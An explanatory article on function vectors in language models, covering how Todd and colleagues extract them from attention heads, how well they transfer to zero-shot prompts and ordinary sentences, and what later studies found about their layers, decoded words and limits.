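# Eric Todd on what function vectors can do: transfer to new prompts, decoded vocabulary and composition

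## How Todd and his colleagues extract a function vector

A function vector is a list of numbers, computed from a language model's internal activity, that represents a task such as giving a word's opposite or naming a country's capital. Adding the vector to the model's internal activity as it processes an unrelated prompt tends to make the model perform that task. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced the idea in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, which was released as a preprint in October 2023 and appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024.

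According to Khoury College of Computer Sciences' page *Eric Todd*, Todd, the first author, studied applied and computational mathematics at Brigham Young University and became a doctoral student of David Bau at Northeastern University in Boston in 2022. Todd was still at Northeastern for *In-Context Algebra*, a later paper with Brinkmann, Bau and other colleagues at ICLR 2026, on how small models infer the meaning of unfamiliar symbols.

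The 2023 paper is about in-context learning, a model's ability to do a task after seeing examples of it in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the pairs "big, small" and "short, tall" and then the word "bright", a capable model infers the unstated rule and continues with "dark". Earlier researchers had explained this ability as a form of copying, or had compared it in theory with learning procedures such as gradient descent. Todd and colleagues asked whether some part of the model's internal state encodes the task itself. They wanted causal evidence, meaning a state that makes the model do the task when moved to another prompt, rather than one that merely correlates with the task.

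### Hidden states and attention heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models in this research are transformers, which process the tokens through a stack of layers. For each token the model holds a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates by adding to it. At the last token of the prompt, the update at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

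Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on one token position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

The method depends on each component only adding its output to a running sum. This lets a researcher record what a component contributed on one prompt and insert that contribution into the model's processing of another prompt.

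### From an average hidden state to a search for heads

The method grew out of a simple experiment in which Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on prompts that demonstrated antonyms. They averaged the last token's hidden state after layer 12 across these prompts. Then they gave GPT-J a zero-shot prompt, which contains only a query word and no examples, and added the average to the hidden state at the same layer. GPT-J produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

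The average hidden state therefore carries some information about the task. But by layer 12 the hidden state has accumulated the output of every component in the first twelve layers, including whatever they computed about the format of the prompt. Todd and his colleagues set out to find the components that supply the task information and to leave out the rest.

Todd and his colleagues searched only the attention heads. In *Opening AI's Black Box*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd called attention "a natural place to look". If a prompt never states the task, the model must infer it from earlier tokens, and attention is how a transformer moves information between tokens. His second reason was that each head works in a small subspace of the hidden state, which makes it a natural bottleneck.

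### Scoring the heads and adding them up

The extraction starts with ordinary prompts for one task $t$. Todd and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, each with ten worked examples and a query, and kept only prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer first. For every head they averaged the output at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

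$P_t$ is the set of prompts. They share a task but use different words, so averaging over them should remove most of what is specific to any one query.

Next the authors needed a setting in which the model lacks the task, so that they could see which heads restore it. They built shuffled-label prompts, 25 per task, by mixing up the answers among the ten examples. An antonym prompt might then pair "big" with "tall" and "short" with "cold". The format and the kind of words survive, and the rule that links them does not. While the model processed such a prompt $\tilde p$, the authors replaced the output of a single head with that head's average from the intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer $y$ rose. They call the rise the causal indirect effect:

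$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = P\left(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\right) - P\left(y \mid \tilde p\right)$$

Averaging over the shuffled prompts $\tilde P_t$ of each task, and then over the set of tasks $T$, gives each head one score, its average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

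The authors ranked the heads by this score and put the highest into a set $A$. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The numbers in this antonym example are invented. Suppose that GPT-J gives "dark" a probability of 0.04 after a shuffled-label prompt ending in "bright". Replacing one head's output with its antonym average raises the probability to 0.10, so the indirect effect is 0.06. On a second shuffled prompt, ending in "early", the same replacement raises the probability of "late" from 0.12 to 0.14, an effect of 0.02. The mean over the two prompts is 0.04. The real procedure uses 25 prompts for each task and then averages across tasks. Suppose also that three heads have the largest average effects, and that hidden states have only two numbers instead of thousands. If those heads'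 antonym averages are (0.5, −0.2), (0.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.1), the antonym function vector is their sum, (0.9, 0.3).

The set $A$ is the same for every task. For example, the function vectors for antonyms and for French translation come from the same heads, but the averages are taken over different prompts.

Todd and his colleagues add the function vector to the hidden state of the last token at one chosen layer. They justify summing the outputs of heads from several layers by noting that all heads write into the same running sum, and that earlier researchers had swapped neighbouring transformer layers with little change in the result. In GPT-J, adding the vector on zero-shot prompts raises mean accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding a layer's average hidden state raises it only to 9.5%.

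The shuffled prompts used for scoring only partly hide the task, since GPT-J still answers 39.1% of the queries on them correctly for the six main tasks. For example, a shuffled list of capital cities still shows that the answers are capital cities. The score may therefore favour heads that carry the link between question and answer over heads that carry only the type of answer. The procedure also changes one head at a time, so it could miss a head that matters only in combination with another.

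### Ten heads out of 448

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers, and Todd and his colleagues used ten of them. They chose ten because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number, although some tasks kept improving with more. The largest average indirect effect of any head in GPT-J is about 0.053, which means that restoring the most influential head raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average. Todd said on The Cognitive Revolution that one head was not enough to flip the model's prediction and that the effect became significant at around ten.

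For larger models the authors increased the number of heads roughly in proportion:

| Model | Parameters | Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Heads in the function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28 × 16 | 448 | 10 (2.2%) |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 20 (2.0%) |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 50 (3.1%) |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 44 × 64 | 2,816 | 50 (1.8%) |
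| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 80 × 64 | 5,120 | 100 (2.0%) |

The strongest single head has a slightly smaller effect in larger models, about 0.047 in the smallest Llama 2 and 0.037 in the largest, as more heads contribute.

The authors assembled over 40 tasks, most of them simple. In some the model has to produce a word that is not in the prompt; in others it has to pick one out, such as the last item of a list or the person named in a sentence. Six tasks carry the main results:

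- Antonym: give the opposite of a word.
- Capitalize: repeat a word with a capital first letter.
- Country-Capital: name a country's capital city.
- English-French: translate an English word into French.
- Present-Past: put a present-tense verb into the simple past.
- Singular-Plural: give the plural of a noun.

The antonym dataset has 2,398 pairs from an existing linguistic collection, the English-French dataset has 4,705 pairs, and the country-capital dataset has 197 pairs that came from ChatGPT. To rank the heads in GPT-J, Todd and his colleagues averaged the indirect effect over 18 tasks, fewer than the paper's headline figure. All 18 require the model to produce a new word, and on each of them GPT-J with ten examples did better than always giving the most common answer would.

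### Largely the same heads for different tasks

Todd and colleagues found that the heads with large effects in GPT-J stay fairly consistent from one task to the next. This breakdown by task is better evidence that tasks share heads than the set chosen by an average over 18 tasks, because averaging favors heads that matter for many of them. On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd said a small set of heads seemed to mediate all of the 40-odd tasks, like a path along which the model communicates what the task is. Bau called this "the big surprise". He said the heads first picked out for antonyms turned out to be largely the ones that mattered for translation as well, though it would have been easy to imagine heads specific to antonyms.

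Most of these heads are in the early-middle layers of GPT-J. On prompts with examples, they attend mostly to the answers in the example pairs, which fits the idea that they collect information about the task from those answers.

### The same discovery by another route

The finding does not depend on this one procedure. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) posted *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* on the same day as Todd's preprint, according to the function vector project page (2024). They proposed that a model's earlier layers compress the examples in a prompt into a single vector, and its later layers apply that vector to the query.

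To test this, they had to keep the vector independent of the query. They ended the example prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum" in a task about the colours of fruit, followed by an arrow, and saved the arrow's hidden state at an intermediate layer. Then they ran the model on the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at that layer with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and seven models (three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J), this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

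Hendel and colleagues also gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another, and the vector largely overrode the examples. When the examples called for the last item of a list and the vector was for the first item, the model returned the first item 78% of the time. When the examples called for the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

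Hendel and colleagues replace an entire hidden state, whereas Todd and his colleagues add a sum of selected head outputs to the existing one. Replacing the state works well, but it cannot show where in the model the information came from, and Hendel's group says it does not explain how the vector forms. Todd and his colleagues partly explain this by tracing the task information to particular heads.

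### Comparison with heads that copy

Before 2023, the leading candidate for the mechanism behind in-context learning was a different kind of attention head, the induction head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next, so after "A B … A" it promotes "B". Todd and colleagues tested their ten GPT-J heads for this behaviour on sequences of random repeated tokens. Three showed it clearly, but others did not, even though they had the same attention pattern on prompts with examples. This left open which kind of head in-context learning depends on.

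Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction and on Todd's causal measure, then took the top 2% on each score as the induction heads and the function vector heads. Seven of the models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranks similarly on Todd's measure.

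In their main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by replacing each head's output with its average across all the tasks, which erases task-specific information, and then measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. They used 26 tasks to identify the function vector heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, so that the heads would not look important only because they had been chosen using the same tasks. Removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size.

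Because the scores correlate, they repeated the test, removing induction heads except those that were also top function vector heads, and vice versa. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

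Todd's scoring shows that inserting these heads' outputs can supply a missing task, and the removals show that models also rely on the heads when the examples are intact. The comparison with induction heads is not quite even, because the causal score selects heads that raise the probability of correct answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends. Even so, if pure induction heads contributed much in the larger models, removing them should have done more damage than the random baseline.

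Researchers have also used "in-context learning" to mean how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm on this measure than removing function vector heads. They attribute much of the disagreement with earlier research to this difference in definition.

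Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began with high induction scores that fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that copying is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more effective function vector mechanism. The conjecture does not explain why some function vector heads never pass through an induction phase.

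## Triggering tasks without examples and in ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors are portable, meaning that they make a model do the task in prompts unlike those they came from. A vector that worked only on similar prompts might encode little more than their format. The researchers began with question-and-answer prompts that contain no usable examples, then changed the layout of those prompts, and finally used ordinary English sentences.

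### Prompts without usable examples

The researchers extracted the vectors from prompts that put each input on a line beginning "Q:" and each output on a line beginning "A:". The zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts keep this layout. A zero-shot prompt might have "bright" after "Q:" and nothing after "A:", so nothing in it indicates whether the answer should be an antonym, a translation or a definition. In both settings the researchers added the vector about a third of the way through the model's layers and counted an answer as correct if the model ranked it first.

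Averaged over the six main tasks, accuracy rose steeply in all three models:

| Model | Zero-shot, no vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Shuffled labels hide the task only partly, so the zero-shot scores are better evidence that the vector supplies the task. Model size alone does not explain why these scores differ between models, since GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J but gained no more from the vector.

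The averages also don't show how widely accuracy varied between tasks. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with the vector ranged from 83.2% for capital cities to 19.7% for the past tense.

On 34 further tasks, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46.1% accuracy on zero-shot prompts and 80.4% with shuffled labels. Llama 2 70B reached 74.2% and 93.0%. Many of these tasks involve picking an item from the prompt, such as the one animal in a list of objects. A random choice from a list of three is right a third of the time, so these averages are harder to interpret than those for the six main tasks. But Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J picked the correct item much more often with the vector than without it.

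Function vectors had little effect on GPT-J's performance on four tasks: giving a synonym, judging the sentiment of a film review, naming an athlete's sport, and lowercasing a word's first letter. GPT-J can do all four to some degree when given ten examples, so the vectors did not trigger an ability that the model has.

The researchers also tested vectors from the original layout on 20 other layouts in GPT-J. Some used labels such as "Input:" and "Output:" or "text:" and "label:". Others put an arrow between the two words or imitated a mathematical function with "x:" and "f(x):". Adding the vector raised average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% and average shuffled-label accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2%. The scores with the vector varied widely, with standard deviations of 16.7 and 13.8 percentage points respectively. The averages were roughly 15 to 18 points lower than on the original layout,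 so Todd and colleagues are generous in calling the performance similar, but most of the gain over the unaided model remained.

### Ordinary sentences

For the natural-text test, the researchers wrote unfinished sentences with a gap for the query word and let GPT-J continue them. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared in the first five generated tokens, or the first ten for capital cities.

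The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with the vector for four tasks, where "x" stands for the query word. Without the vector, accuracy was at most 2.7% on each of these combinations.

| Unfinished sentence | Antonym | English-French | Present-Past | Singular-Plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2% | 51.2% | 49.3% | 82.9% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7% | 41.7% | 67.2% | 72.2% |
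| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 36.0% |
| A longer passage about looking "x" up in a dictionary | 46.0% | 45.6% | 55.8% | 81.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7% | 44.2% | 57.2% | 77.0% |

Capitalization had the highest accuracy, 76.1% to 97.8% on the same five sentences. For capital cities, the researchers used three sentences about travel or countries, and accuracy ranged from 56.7% to 72.4%. Without the function vector, the model named the capital 23.2% of the time after "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", where a capital is a natural answer.

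Scores on three of the four tasks in the table were lowest with "When I think of x, I usually". The next word in this sentence should be a verb, so GPT-J tends to write "think of" before an answer, which uses some of the five-token limit. A French word can also take several tokens, whereas every word in the antonym dataset is a single token. The limit may therefore explain some of the low French score, but it is a less convincing explanation for the past tense, since common English verbs are usually short.

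The clearest example is the last sentence in the table, which calls for a synonym. GPT-J on its own continues "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for" with "wrong", but with the antonym vector it continues with "correct". Similarly, in the dictionary passage, the model with the vector defines "marriage" as "divorce". The vector can thus outweigh the task plainly set by the sentence, while the continuation stays grammatical.

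The English-French vector sometimes made GPT-J do more than translate a single word. When asked for a synonym of "link", the model answered "lien" and then began to restate the whole sentence in French. After translating "knight" as "chevalier", it went on in imperfect French about reading a book. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector captured more than the one-word translation task in the examples. The design of the test may also contribute, because the researchers added the vector at each new token, which kept pushing the model towards French. A model that has begun to write French is also likely to continue even without the vector.

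### Reading the percentages

The main scores cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out, not ordinary accuracy. For example, if a model with ten examples answered 60 of 100 queries correctly, and the vector alone produced the right answer on 30 of those 60, the reported score would be 50%. Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test in GPT-J on all queries and found similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks.

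Outside the natural-text test, Todd and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. This makes no difference for antonyms, but a longer translation or city name counts as correct if its first token is right, even if the rest would have been wrong.

The natural-text rule is also more lenient because the answer may appear anywhere in a short continuation. The past-tense vector scored 49.3% to 67.2% on four of the sentences and 19.7% on zero-shot prompts, but the two sets of scores measure different things, so they do not show that the vector works better on those sentences.

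### Tests on more models and tasks

*Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) repeated the natural-text test on Llama 2-Chat 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained for conversation. It used the 2023 sentences and four word tasks: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalization. Accuracy was generally lower in the sentences than in question-and-answer prompts, but well above the unaided model's on all four tasks. The failure of GPT-J's synonym vector therefore does not extend to every model.

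Brumley and colleagues also tried two tasks that concern the style of a whole passage, and the vectors made the results worse on both. When the task was to turn a negative review into a positive one, the share of outputs a classifier judged positive fell from 23.8% without the vector to 15.4% with it. The other task was to remove offensive content from a sentence, which they also tested on the original Llama 2 7B. There the share of acceptable outputs fell from 67.2% to 40.5%, with very large variation between runs.

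They found a likely reason in the scores used to select the heads. Vectors worked well on tasks such as naming capitals, where the 20 most influential heads had a large combined effect, and poorly on tasks such as removing offensive content, where that effect was small. If no small group of heads is responsible for a task, summing the outputs of a few heads cannot trigger the task.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest challenge to the claim of robustness. They tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Most of their 11 tasks were translations into or out of English, and the others were antonyms, past tenses and capital cities. For each model and task, they divided the model's zero-shot accuracy with the vector by its accuracy with five examples. They tried the vector at every layer and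 kept the best result.

With default settings, the vector recovered at least 90% of five-example accuracy in only 20% of the model-task pairs. The researchers then searched over the number of heads, from 2 to 1,024, and multiplied the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64, which raised the share to 52%. The task vectors from Hendel's group recovered at least 90% in 35% of pairs.

A 90% threshold is demanding. GPT-J's average of 57.5% in the 2023 paper would also have missed it, although the comparison is rough because that score is relative to performance with ten examples. By default, Da Silva and colleagues also used only 2 or 16 heads for models of up to 14 billion parameters, fewer than the 2023 paper used for the two smaller Llama 2 models. However, the search kept whichever setting scored best on the test words themselves, which inflates the 52%.

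The results at a lower threshold are harder to explain away. With default settings, the vectors recovered at least half of five-example accuracy in only 47% of pairs. The full search raised this to 76%, so in about a quarter of pairs, no setting the researchers tried met even this threshold.

Da Silva and colleagues also found that the number of heads a vector needs differs greatly between models. On capital cities, GPT-J came close to its best result with two heads. Mistral 7B v0.3 showed little effect until the vector included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all its heads. Translation out of English worked poorly in many models and usually needed more heads than other tasks. The researchers compared the models' architectures, including number of layers, number of heads and vocabulary size, and found no pattern that explained which models responded. They did not have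 the resources to train models that differ in only one respect, so the cause remains unknown.

The method has not worked in some later models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors triggered a range of tasks in zero-shot prompts, but that attempts to do this in Gemma 3 models failed.

### Changing the kind of question

All 20 alternative layouts in the 2023 paper are variants of one open-ended form, in which each input is followed by its output and the model writes the next output freely. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, varied the format more. They extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and cause and effect, from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts in English. The multiple-choice prompts required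 the letter of one of four options. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

They compared the vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors that shared a question type had a mean similarity of 0.90. The vectors therefore grouped more by prompt format than by the relation the prompt demonstrated.

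The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word, so multiple-choice vectors don't differ simply because their answers are letters. Three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked in the top ten for every format, and their outputs were also nearly orthogonal across question types.

An example with the word "salty" shows the practical effect. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt with three antonym pairs, then two English-French translation pairs, and then "salty". On its own, the model gave a probability of 49% to the first piece of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added an antonym vector, with these results:

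- A vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
- A vector from open-ended French prompts raised "su" by 31 points and "dou" by 27, apparently the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet".
- A vector from multiple-choice prompts raised an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts begin with a bracket. No antonym was among the five tokens that gained most.

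These findings limit the scope of the 2023 result but don't contradict it. Todd and colleagues showed that vectors transfer between layouts of an open-ended question, and from those questions to sentences that the model also completes freely. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, likewise found that vectors work almost as well after transfer between phrasings, on tasks where they work at all. None of these prompts required a choice among listed options. Opiełka and colleagues describe the portability of function vectors as "strong within families of prompts". On their account, a vector encodes something like "antonym in an open-ended question" rather than "antonym" in general.

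They also looked for heads that represent a relation the same way in every format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, then how closely those similarities tracked whether the prompts shared a relation. They summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get what they call a concept vector. In the "salty" prompt, the antonym concept vector raised "sweet" by 49 points when it came from English prompts, 54 when it came from French prompts and 35 when it came from multiple-choice prompts.

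However, concept vectors cannot replace function vectors. Their effects were usually smaller when the formats matched. They could strengthen a task that the prompt already demonstrated, but they did almost nothing on zero-shot prompts. The two kinds of vector also come from largely different heads. Among the 20 highest-ranked heads for each, they shared four in the smaller Qwen model and at most one in each of the other three models.

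Although function vectors from different formats are nearly orthogonal, the outputs of function vector heads in one format can contain task information that works in another. Opiełka and colleagues averaged the outputs of single heads in one format and inserted them into prompts of another format whose examples no longer showed the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in open-ended English prompts by up to 0.23. In the opposite direction, the largest gain was only 0.02.

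Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted working function vectors from written instructions that describe a task instead of demonstrating it. The attention heads that mattered for instructions only partly overlapped with those that mattered for examples, and using both kinds of vector together brought benefits that neither gave alone.

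## What layers and decoded words show about the vectors

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector identifies a task and the rest of the model carries it out, much as a computer program can store a reference to a function without running it, then use that reference to run the function later on new input. They argue against the simpler explanation that the vector is a word-vector offset, a fixed vector that turns the representation of one word into that of a related word. If the same offset led from every country to its capital, such as from "France" to "Paris" and from "Italy" to "Rome", a model could name any capital by adding that offset to the country's representation, without a separate procedure.

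### Where the vector stops working

The researchers got the best results when they added the vector to zero-shot prompts at early and middle layers, and accuracy fell to near zero at late ones. The drop came at around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The largest models had the strongest effects and the steepest drops. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern for the task vectors of Hendel's group, which had the strongest effects in middle layers.

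Todd and colleagues infer that the function vector triggers nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. Each layer adds to a running sum, so an offset that pointed from the query to the answer should carry through to the output wherever it was added, including at the last layers. They contrast function vectors with the word-vector offsets that Merullo and other researchers had found in transformers, which work best in late layers and have little effect in early ones.

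A fixed vector could fail at late layers for more mundane reasons, even if it triggers nothing nonlinear at earlier ones. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that hidden states change in length from layer to layer. Each component of the network also rescales its input before using it. To use invented numbers, a vector of length 10 changes a hidden state of length 50 substantially but one of length 200 only slightly. Late layers may also encode information in a different form from the layers that supplied the vector.

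The 2023 paper does not rule this out, because it includes no test with vectors rescaled to suit each layer. The first antonym experiment provides a partial control. There, the researchers added the average hidden state to the same layer it came from, so it had the right length and form, and its effects were also concentrated in the middle layers. But an average hidden state contains much besides the task, and that extra content could be what spoils its effect in late layers.

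Later experiments make length alone an unlikely explanation. *From Stories to Features* (2026) rescaled vectors for 1,035 pairs of opposed features to the typical hidden-state length at each layer, and still found that they were effective across a broad range of middle layers. Nadaf took a separate vector from each layer, added it back at that layer and tried strengths from 0.5 to 5. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer averaged 6.5 for capital cities and 11.0 for antonyms. However, neither experiment used sums of attention-head outputs, so this explanation still hasn't been tested directly on Todd's vectors.

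In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors directly instead of extracting them, and these worked at arbitrary layers, including late ones. They also found that a task vector's influence spreads through the network in a largely linear way. Later layers rotate a vector added early towards directions that favour the relevant answers, but mostly just rescale one added late. If a vector works only after this rotation, adding it too late will fail even though the rotation is linear. The 2023 argument leaves out this possibility.

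The drop is therefore good evidence that the vector needs later layers to have its effect, but weak evidence that those layers do something nonlinear. In Llama 2 70B, adding the vector somewhat before layer 48 still works and adding it afterwards does not, so something the task needs probably happens near layer 48. This fits the paper's appendix, which attributes the effect to computation in the middle layers, better than its main text, which refers to late layers.

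Todd described this picture informally on The Cognitive Revolution. He sees a transformer as first working out from the context what to do, perhaps in the first half of the network, and then using that to predict the next token. On this view, the function vector heads act just before the prediction begins.

The layer pattern might also have depended on how the researchers add the vector. In GPT-J they usually add it at layer 9, but one of the ten heads whose outputs make up the vector is in layer 24, so that head's output enters the network much earlier than usual. Todd and colleagues therefore tried adding each head's average output at its own layer. This typically reached the same peak accuracy, though it did worse for French and better for the past tense, so the effect does not come from adding all the outputs at one layer. This check cannot reproduce the late drop, because it has no single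 insertion layer to vary.

### The words a vector decodes to

Decoding a vector means passing it through the model's own output layer, as if it were a final hidden state, to see which words it favours. An offset that simply pushed the model towards capital cities should decode to capital cities. Todd and colleagues found that many function vectors do decode to words of the right kind:

| Task | Five most favoured tokens |
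|---|---|
| Country-Capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Singular-Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Present-Past | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Capitalize | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English-French | mostly meaningless symbols and word fragments |

The antonym vector decodes to words about reversal, which describe the task better than they answer any particular query. The German and Spanish translation vectors decode to similar nonsense to the French one.

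Readable decoded words are a poor guide to whether a vector works. In GPT-J, the French vector produces correct translations 44.7% of the time. Two of the four vectors that had little effect on the model decode to readable words. The vector for naming an athlete's sport decodes perfectly, to "basketball", "football", "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis", and the vector for judging film reviews decodes to "positive" and "negative".

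### Rebuilding a vector from its words

To test whether the favoured words account for a vector's effect, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from its words alone. They decoded the function vector $v_t$ into a probability for every word, kept only the $k$ most probable words, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. Call the result $Q_{tk}$. They then searched for a new vector whose own decoding, $D(v)$, matched it:

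$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_v \mathrm{CE}\left(Q_{tk}, D(v)\right)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is smallest when the two distributions agree. If the words were all that mattered, the rebuilt vector should work as well as the original. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J:

| Task | Original vector | Matching the top 100 words | Matching all 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
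| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country-Capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English-French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present-Past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular-Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

When rebuilt from their top 100 decoded words, four of the six vectors scored about the same as GPT-J's average with no vector. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors carry needed information beyond their top decoded words, and the result supports this for those four tasks. But the test is somewhat harsh, because the target gives zero probability to every word outside the top 100. The rebuilt vector must therefore suppress all other words, including many correct answers.

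The capital-cities task is the exception because its dataset has so few countries that 100 words may cover much of the answer set. A vector that does little more than favour the right kind of word can therefore do well on it.

The shortfall with the full vocabulary is harder to interpret. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, and the output layer rescales it to a standard length before computing some 50,000 word scores from it. With so many more scores than numbers, an exact match on every score would determine almost everything about the vector except its length. The missing accuracy can therefore hardly come from task information that the full set of scores leaves out.

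Two other causes are more likely. The rebuilt vector may have the wrong length, which matters when the researchers add it to a hidden state. The match is also close but not exact. Cross-entropy gives very little weight to improbable words, so two vectors can decode to the same likely words and still differ in directions that matter to the middle layers. The capital-city scores suggest that something besides vocabulary changed, because accuracy fell from 58.1% to 29.0% when the rebuilt vector had to match more of the original's vocabulary. Both scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 percentage points.

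### Different words for different queries

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix gives more direct evidence. The researchers added a vector to GPT-J and measured which words gained most in log-probability. With the capital-city vector and the query "South Africa", the first piece of "Pretoria" gained 4.7, roughly a hundredfold increase in probability, and the beginnings of "Johannesburg" and "Durban" gained at least 4.0. "London", which the vector itself decodes to, gained only 1.3. For "Syria", "Damascus" gained most, at 4.9, followed by other Syrian cities.

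This is difficult to square with a vector that travels unchanged to the output. Suppose that $h$ is the final hidden state without the vector and $W$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into word scores. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the new scores would be

$$W(h + v_t) = Wh + Wv_t$$

The added term $Wv_t$ does not depend on the query, so the same words would gain most for every country. The same holds if the later layers are linear, because the vector would still add the same amount to the output for every query. In GPT-J the words that gained most were different for each country, so the later layers must combine the vector with the query in a nonlinear way. The linear spread that Yang and colleagues describe could explain how a vector favours the right kind of answer, but not how it favours Pretoria for one country and Damascus for another.

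The paper shows only a handful of such queries, for three tasks, but they also reveal effects that accuracy scores miss. GPT-J with the French vector got "wolf" wrong, but "lou", the beginning of the correct "loup", still gained 6.3.

### Steering where no answer is readable

Nadaf compared steering with decoding on a larger scale in 2026, using 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The decoding method was the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate hidden states. Nadaf had expected to find tasks where the lens could decode the answer but steering failed. With accuracy above 10% counted as success, both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering alone succeeded in ten, the lens alone in three, and neither method in one.

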